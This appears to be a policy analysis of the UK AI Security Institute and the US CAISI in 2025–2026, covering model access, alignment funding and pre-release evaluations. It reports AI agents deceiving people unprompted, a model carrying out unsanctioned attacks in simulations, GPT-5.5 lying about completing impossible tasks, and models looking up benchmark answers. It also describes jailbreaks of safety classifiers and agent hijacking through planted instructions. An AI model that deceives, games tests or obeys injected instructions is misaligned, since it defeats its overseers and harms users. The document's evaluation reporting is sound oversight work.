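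Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI called their behaviour the clearest real-world sign of autonomy and deception it had seen without specific prompting. It could not say how far the agents were treating the situation as fiction, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The tests show that it can happen, which many people had doubted, but ten runs under unusually permissive conditions are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

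The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would keep investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI and would ask METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, for an independent review. It suspended its highest-risk cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, AISI announced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and said it could now resume most of its testing. A few days earlier, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

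### How AISI lost access and got it back

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

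Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a group of American organisations. The request also seems to have covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all came out on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

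The administration reversed its decision in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relayed the report.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer. It is hard to know how much testing the interruption prevented, because AISI had suspended its riskiest cyber tests for part of the same period.

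No British law prevented companies from complying with the American request. Despite Kyle's promise to make the voluntary agreements mandatory, AISI still had no legal power to compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November 2026. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This episode is better evidence for the pessimists than the change of name, because AISI's testers kept their jobs and their interest in catastrophic risks, yet a request from a foreign government was enough to keep the newest models from them.

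### Money, staff and directors

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not shrink after the renaming. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Longterm Wiki's rough figures for 2024 were £50 million and 30 technical staff. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan. AISI also funds alignment research by outsiders.

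The institute's leadership was less settled. Adam Beaumont, its director at the end of 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that he had joined only a few months before. He was interim director and then returned to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* also reports that Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became the institute's chief strategy officer, and that the government has scrapped the ministry it began under.

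A month later Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer since 2024, became its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Ian Hogarth remained chair. The choice of these two leaders suggests that ministers did not want to turn AISI away from its original purpose.

### What AISI dropped or kept private

Bias did disappear from the institute's work, as ministers had said it would. The Trends Report covers persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in finance, but has no chapter or section on discrimination.

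AISI itself also published little about particular products for most of its first year under the new name. Its index shows no evaluation of a named company's model between the joint report on o1 in December 2024 and the Anthropic study in November 2025. AISI was testing throughout that time, and companies can describe its tests in the documents they publish with a new model.

The Trends Report only partly made up for this, since AISI named neither models nor companies in its results. Readers learn that some companies protect their models far better than others, but not which ones. AISI said it wanted to show trends, not compare developers, and that it withheld the details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse. The second reason is a good one, but leaving out the names mainly spares the companies embarrassment, and AISI depends on their goodwill. By late October 2026, the index also contained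 no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

### When testing before release is too late

In October 2026 AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear during development itself. A test shortly before launch cannot prevent harm from a model that a company has already been using internally for months. AISI set out the practices it thought most urgent and offered to develop them with industry, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

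The institute was blunter in a private letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, which he released the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript. The institute told him that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It said how far this will go is "highly uncertain", and did not rule out AI that builds more capable AI without any human involvement.

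AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). More testing would help expose those limitations, but overcoming them will take better alignment and control methods.

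## Does the British government still pay for alignment research?

The British government still pays for alignment research. AISI launched its main fund for this work, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name. By February 2026 the fund had grown from about £15 million to over £27 million. AISI then postponed the second round of grants, which ministers had promised for that summer. Its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team also left to found a nonprofit that soon had, from a single donor, more than four times as much money as the Alignment Project.

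### How the fund began

The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two other grant schemes that AISI had in early 2025. One supported 20 projects on the risks AI poses to systems that society depends on, such as financial markets and energy grids. The other, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March, less than three weeks after the renaming, and offered up to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse.

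Ministers announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered up to £1 million per project for work on AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions, which can happen without the involvement of criminals or hostile states. Researchers could also apply for a share of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits, and private investors would back start-ups that wanted to sell alignment methods.

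Funding others to invent better methods on this scale was new for AISI. Loss of control was on its first list of priorities, but its early technical work was mostly testing. Peter Kyle, then still technology secretary, somewhat overstated the continuity when he said that this kind of work had been at the heart of what AISI did "since day one".

Kyle justified the fund as good for national security and economic growth. Ministers argued that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it more. A government can want alignment research for both reasons without intending to restrain any company, so the fund is better evidence of what AISI works on than of how much power it has. Britain also didn't have to defy Washington to set it up. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier.

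### Whose money is it?

Much of the £27 million is not British public money. The largest published contribution is OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million that AISI added in February 2026. The AI Security Institute lists these other backers:

- **Public bodies:** AISI itself, two British research funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA), the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.
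- **Companies:** Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic.
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

Ministers did not say how much the government itself was contributing, either at the launch or in the February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without OpenAI's money, about £21 million remains, which includes contributions from other companies, philanthropies and foreign governments, so the British taxpayer's share must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. It is also unclear whether the totals include the value of the AWS computing credits.

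Company funding raises a concern about independence because AISI tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant does not influence how AISI selects projects and only increases the number of already vetted proposals that AISI can fund. The timetable supports this. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a mid-October 2025 deadline for full proposals and scheduled decisions for November. OpenAI announced its grant three months later, too late to have had much influence on what researchers proposed. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the money.

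OpenAI also said it wanted outsiders to do this work because its own researchers have the advantage on projects that need the newest models and a lot of computing power, but often not on more exploratory and conceptual work. It wanted ideas that would still be useful if today's main methods stopped working. This argument is sensible, and a company that believed it would defeat its own purpose by steering grants towards its own views.

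The companies' influence is more likely to matter later. AISI already depended on their goodwill for access to unreleased models, and it now depends on some of them for part of its grant budget, which gives it another reason to hesitate before publishing findings that would embarrass them. There is no evidence that the grants have had this effect. The sums are small for companies of this size, and most of the researchers who receive the grants have their own employers.

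The fund's advisers have overlapping interests as well. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on both the advisory board and OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind.

### How AISI chose 60 projects

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in the first funding round, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply. AISI judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101.

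Each shortlisted applicant then worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor" from AISI, who helped improve the plan, the budget and the explanation of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI chose 60, or about one in 13 of the original applications. The government says the winning projects are in eight countries.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average was about £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a few years but not to train a large model. AISI's rules required monthly payment in arrears as projects reached agreed milestones, and allowed a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. This protects public money but must be harder on a new nonprofit without savings than on a large university.

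### What the researchers are trying to do

Applicants had to address one of two questions from the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how people can prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems try, or how developers can build systems that do not try. The wording fits the institute's name, but the problem is still the loss of control that AISI's founders described in 2023.

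AISI arranged the agenda by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that specialists could find questions their methods might answer. It wanted mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as people who already worked on AI. One of its advisers, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, argued for theoretical methods with provable guarantees because a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". Training searches a huge range of possible behaviours for those that earn the most reward, so it tends to find the gaps in any safeguard that works only most of the time. A proof would rule out those gaps, as long as its assumptions held.

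AISI described three of the projects in some detail to illustrate the range.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain rather than act. Language models learn from human writing, which includes lies, sales talk and manipulation as well as facts, so a model trained to imitate all of it may pick up the bad habits. LawZero wants its system to track where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it. The system could then learn that a company calls its product safe without treating the claim as true.

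Scientist AI also divides its reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little "agency" as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own and so have no reason to deceive anyone.

The design depends on the written exchange containing the components' real reasons, which is difficult to confirm from the text alone. Companies that sell agents also may not adopt a system designed to be less agentic. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which is an awkward overlap, although the advisers guide the fund's direction and other experts reviewed the proposals.

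**Changing the rules an AI works under.** The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism designers ask what rules would lead self-interested people to a good result. In one well-known type of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what they think the item is worth, whatever their character. Information designers ask who should know what, and when.

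Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are applying these tools to AI systems. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. They are also studying "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers, and which has no close human equivalent. For instance, a supervisor could question a system twice about the same event, erasing its memory of the first answer in between, and compare the answers, since a lie is harder to keep consistent without a memory of telling it.

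This approach is attractive because it might work even on a system whose goals are wrong. But an economist needs some idea of what the participants want to design rules for them, and nobody can yet reliably determine an AI system's goals.

**Predicting where training will end up.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's billions of numbers during training. Training is like a ball rolling over a hilly landscape, where height represents the model's error. With most optimisers, the ball slows as if by friction and settles in one of many valleys, and it is hard to predict which. This matters because two models can make equally few errors in training and still behave differently in a new situation.

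Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method in which the ball loses no energy and keeps moving. Its behaviour then follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can predict how likely training is to end in one region rather than another. The Stanford team will test the method on larger models. It will also try a change to the attention blocks of a transformer (the parts of a language model that relate words to each other), which might make training faster.

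The next question, and the most important one for alignment, is whether the researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards an aligned solution when a misaligned one is simpler. Even if they can, they would still need a way to identify which solutions are aligned, because a better optimiser does not provide one.

In February 2026, AISI described plans but no results. Even the earliest projects are very unlikely to have started before late 2025, so by December 2026 they had been running for at most about a year. That is a short time for theoretical work, and too short to judge whether the fund chose its projects well.

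### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK government promised that a second round of alignment research funding would open in the summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) told prospective applicants the same. By August, AISI was instead saying in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

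AISI gave no reason in the notice, but money and staffing are two likely ones. Ministers had called £27 million "available" in February, but AISI later described that sum as what it had awarded in the first round alone, so a second round of similar size would have needed new contributions. The team that ran the fund was also losing people, including the institute's chief scientist, just as the new round would have opened.

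The existing projects need not change much, since AISI pays them month by month. But the postponement is the best direct evidence that British support for alignment research has weakened. A single round of grants can start many projects, but academics deciding whether to move into a new field, or take on a doctoral student in it, will want to know whether there will be another round.

### Why the chief scientist left

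Geoffrey Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving AISI. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his reasons were mainly personal. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for his family and would start an alignment research nonprofit there. He had mixed feelings about leaving, called AISI his "favourite job to date" and said he would continue to advise it.

Irving does not seem to have thought the new name had ruined the institute. He hoped to keep working with AISI, which gave him good reason to be polite, but his praise was specific. He wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways lessened during his two years there, because good results had won AISI more freedom. He had seen technical research inform policy choices, starting with the wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. He thought the range of useful things a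 government could do about AI had seemed to shrink for a while but had recently "expanded enormously". He urged experienced researchers to apply for his job.

When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had the best models and the most computing power. By 2026 he thought this had been "a bad take". Some work needs a company's resources, but he believed that companies' safety teams were exploring only a narrow set of strategies, partly out of groupthink, and that these might not be enough.

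The new nonprofit launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Irving brought Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other researchers from AISI's alignment team, and they joined with Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Jack Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the words "Alignment is not on track". He co-founded Anthropic, one of the Alignment Project's backers. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed the nonprofit Resolution because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

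Before anyone trains an AI system, Resolution wants reasons for confidence that it will be safe. Its founders think that AI companies mostly react to problems, correcting a model after it behaves badly without learning when the correction will fail. They hope to understand training's effects on a model well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. They also hope to prove "asymptotic guarantees", which show that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training continues for long enough on enough data.

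Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove any for neural networks as they are. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can. It also plans to have AI systems do much of the research, although its founders are not confident that this will work in time. Irving had already written that none of his new organisation's bets was "all that likely to work" by itself.

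Resolution gave two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. It wanted to pursue ideas that their safety teams neglect, and if it found only evidence that alignment is very hard, it could more easily be loud about that from outside ("We might need to yell"). Neither reason is a complaint about working for the British government, where Irving had been free to pursue unfashionable ideas and to brief ministers. But a nonprofit can pay more, hire in California and speak without government approval.

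### One donor's grant against the whole fund

Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, granted Resolution up to $160 million (about £119 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant in February). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

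| | Alignment Project | Resolution's grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Over £27 million | About £119 million |
| Firm part | Paid monthly as projects reach milestones | About £81 million |
| Who pays | Governments, companies and philanthropies | One philanthropy |
| Who receives it | About 60 projects in eight countries | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Time to a decision | 14 to 16 weeks from launch, as planned | Six weeks from the first conversation |

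The firm part of the grant alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project, and the whole grant is worth almost two years of AISI's entire budget. Comparing speed is less fair to AISI, which had to sort through more than 800 applications, many from people it had never met, while Coefficient Giving judged one proposal from people with long records in the field.

The two sums also fund different approaches. Sixty teams in different disciplines will try more ideas than one organisation can, and if 55 of them fail, the other five may still justify the expense. A single large team can afford better engineers, much more computing power and the tight security it may need before companies will share their best models. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The plans complement each other, and Irving helped create both.

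The biggest change is that the British government is now a smaller funder relative to others. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project in February, it called the project one of the largest funding efforts for independent alignment research to date. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety, but only part of a much bigger increase. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and related training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it was on course for over $1 billion in 2026. Those totals cover more than alignment, but the Alignment Project's entire fund, at about $36 million, is around a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

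### Who still works on alignment at AISI?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still has an alignment team. In October 2026 the institute was advertising for someone to lead the team's work on modelling and reducing the risks from AI agents. It also wanted researchers and engineers for an Alignment Red Team, which looks for misalignment by attacking or provoking models. It was inviting interest from potential research directors, as Irving had hoped.

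Both vacancies are for work closer to testing and near-term defence than to the theory that Irving's group took to Resolution, though two posts are weak evidence about a whole research programme. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* still includes developing ways to reduce risks as well as testing them. AISI will find it hard to replace the people who knew how to do the more speculative part. It had also offered its grant-holders advice from its own alignment researchers throughout their projects, and with several of those researchers gone, the 60 teams may get less of it.

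Irving's reflections suggest why alignment will always be unusual work for a testing institute. AISI can try to break safeguards that companies already have, such as those against helping with biological weapons. But when it began work on controlling misbehaving models, no company had defences of that kind, so its researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun monitoring their models for this purpose. Alignment research is even further from testing, because it concerns methods that may not exist yet for future models. An institute under pressure to report on the latest models will find it easy to postpone.

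### Where the newer money is going

ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, has also paid for this kind of work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Its theory teams set out to develop a mathematical language for describing some part of the world, what counts as safe there, and a proof that an AI system will stay within those limits. For an AI that runs a power grid, engineers would describe the grid, state which voltages are safe, and require a proof that the AI will never leave that range. They could then rely on the proof without having to trust the AI, but they would still have to trust their description of the grid, because a proof based on an inaccurate description may not hold for the real grid.

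The programme's stated aim is now rather different. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes it as showing that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical computer systems and infrastructure. Using AI to protect other systems is valuable but is not the same as making the AI itself trustworthy. ARIA's open call for proposals is for cybersecurity. ARIA lists Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning-theoretic AI safety, the theory project that seems nearest to the Alignment Project's agenda, as closed, though that may only mean the grant ended on schedule.

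The government's most recent spending supports the same conclusion. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, says that the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It does not mention alignment grants. Some money has plainly moved towards cybersecurity, as one would expect if the pessimists were right about British priorities, but a serious cyberattack on a ministry had also just given the government a separate reason to spend more on it.

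On the same day, Burnham told MPs that people must remain in control of AI, and his first principle was that AI "does what we want". Byrne records that AISI, in its letter to Burnham, also warned that capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them". Some of the £500 million could yet go to alignment researchers, either on AISI's own staff or through the academic grants it still expects to offer.

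## Did the American centre go on testing models before release?

CAISI kept testing unreleased American models after the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The number of companies that had publicly agreed to such tests rose from two to five in May 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from the companies, because CAISI's full reports from that year were all about Chinese models.

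### What the companies disclosed

The earliest case after the renaming is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British testers attacked several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that watch for attempts to get dangerous help out of a model. They did this before the release of Opus 4.1 and of its predecessor, Opus 4. (Opus 4 came out in May 2025, when the American body was still US AISI.)

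Anthropic gave the testers far more access than an ordinary user gets. They could work with models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, read about weaknesses Anthropic had already found, and see how the filters scored each attack. They found several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. Anthropic patched some of these flaws and, after one attack, redesigned the safeguard entirely. It did not say which government's testers found which flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how much CAISI contributed.

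OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and use other software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. The testers then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

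CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was useful, but it was only partly an example of testing before release. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, but attacked it after the launch. The public was probably already using it when CAISI found the flaws.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is a better example. Its system card (the developer's description of a new model and its tests) briefly covers CAISI's work before the launch. According to OpenAI, CAISI received a version close to the final one and another that refused fewer requests. Testers need the second because a refusal can be mistaken for an inability to answer.

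In biology, CAISI and other government bodies tested whether GPT-5.5 could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had set up to answer everything. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 beat OpenAI's earlier models at solving hacking puzzles and finding vulnerabilities, but specialists who tested it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

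The system card gives no figures for any of CAISI's findings, so readers can see the direction of change but not its pace. AISI tested the same model, and its results, a few lines further down, include scores and margins of error that give a rough idea of the pace. For example, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks when it had five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4.

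CAISI's part also does not cover loss of control. For that, OpenAI relied on Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, although it saw no sign of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. This kind of lying seems demonstrable, but CAISI's published results on American models do not cover it.

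### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI was much more forthcoming about Chinese models. Its first big report, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises, appeared on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A shorter report in December covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the main models solved, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

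| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
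| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick presented the September report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That is fair for hacking, where the best American model scored at least 30 points higher than DeepSeek's V3.1 on both tests, but exaggerated in other areas. V3.1 came within about a point of the leader on MMLU-Pro and beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight tests. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight, which matters to many users because gpt-oss was the open American model in the group and DeepSeek's models are open too.

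The security findings were more worrying than the scores. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

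CAISI also tested whether the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

In its December report, CAISI was slightly ungenerous in calling Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The model scored the same as V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and beat every American model in the table on one of the mathematics tests.

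### DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated and that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
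| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
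| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI borrowed the method behind the overall rating from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results.

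On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 12 times the odds. If V4 Pro had an even chance at some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The eight-month lag comes from V4 Pro's similarity to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures differed, putting V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI could defend its findings better than one might expect from an agency whose minister wanted American AI to dominate. It had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and had reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out that it was running the model badly.

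The eight-month estimate still depends heavily on three tests. V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but never more than seven points behind on the other six. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, but used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, and it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from part of that test. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench or the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, because the tasks are not public. Keeping them private prevents developers from training models on them, but it means that readers have to trust CAISI's scores.

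AISI's later tests give some support to CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind across all abilities. They put the model five months behind on short cyber tasks and further behind on a long simulated attack. CAISI also reported a finding that was probably unwelcome to Lutnick. In September 2025 it had said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

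### Publishing mostly on rivals

Carvao complained in July 2025 that the renamed institute put global competition ahead of public accountability. The DeepSeek report, published two months later, is a good example. Its measurements look sound, but a minister used them to sell American products, and a company that wanted to know which American model was easiest to jailbreak would have found no comparable report.

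In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish its findings. CAISI could also download those models without anyone's permission, but like AISI, it depended on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased American models. Its focus on Chinese models was therefore not simply a decision to go easy on its partners.

CAISI published some unflattering facts about American models. NIST reported in a post on cheating in evaluations that GPT-5 looked up solutions on the internet in three instances on Cybench, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. None of the other models it checked, including two of DeepSeek's, did this. These findings are minor next to a 94% jailbreak rate, but they are some evidence against the idea that CAISI hid everything awkward.

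*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a different complaint. It pointed out that the government had disclosed neither its agreements with AI companies nor the tests it planned to use on their unreleased models. It also warned that officials might one day hold models back without explaining why, and argued that standard tests should come from the free market. The point about secrecy is stronger than the case for leaving tests to the market, where DeepSeek had published a flattering comparison of itself with Opus 4.6, which suggests that a government examiner is useful.

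### How many of the 40 evaluations are public?

On 5 May 2026 CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), attributes the number to the agency. There is no independent way to check it, because CAISI published no list. CAISI also did not define an evaluation, so the biology and cyber tests of GPT-5.5 might count as one or as two, and so might tests of an early and a late version of the same model.

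By that date the American body had published five reports on named models under its old and new names. Two were joint reports with AISI from late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other three covered DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all five are included in the total, the public could read at most about one evaluation in eight.

The true share of evaluations with published reports may be lower. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* refers to "more than 40 such evaluations" directly after a sentence about testing under agreements with developers, so the count may cover only those tests. NIST has announced no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. If the count leaves out the Chinese models, only the two joint reports from 2024 cover evaluations in it, and since its renaming CAISI has published no full report on an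 evaluation carried out under an agreement.

The companies' accounts fill a little of the gap, though each company chose what to disclose. The accounts cover GPT-5.5, ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters, and Anthropic also lists CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced the total alongside new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The full texts of all five agreements are private, so the comparison below relies on NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements.

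| | 2024 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
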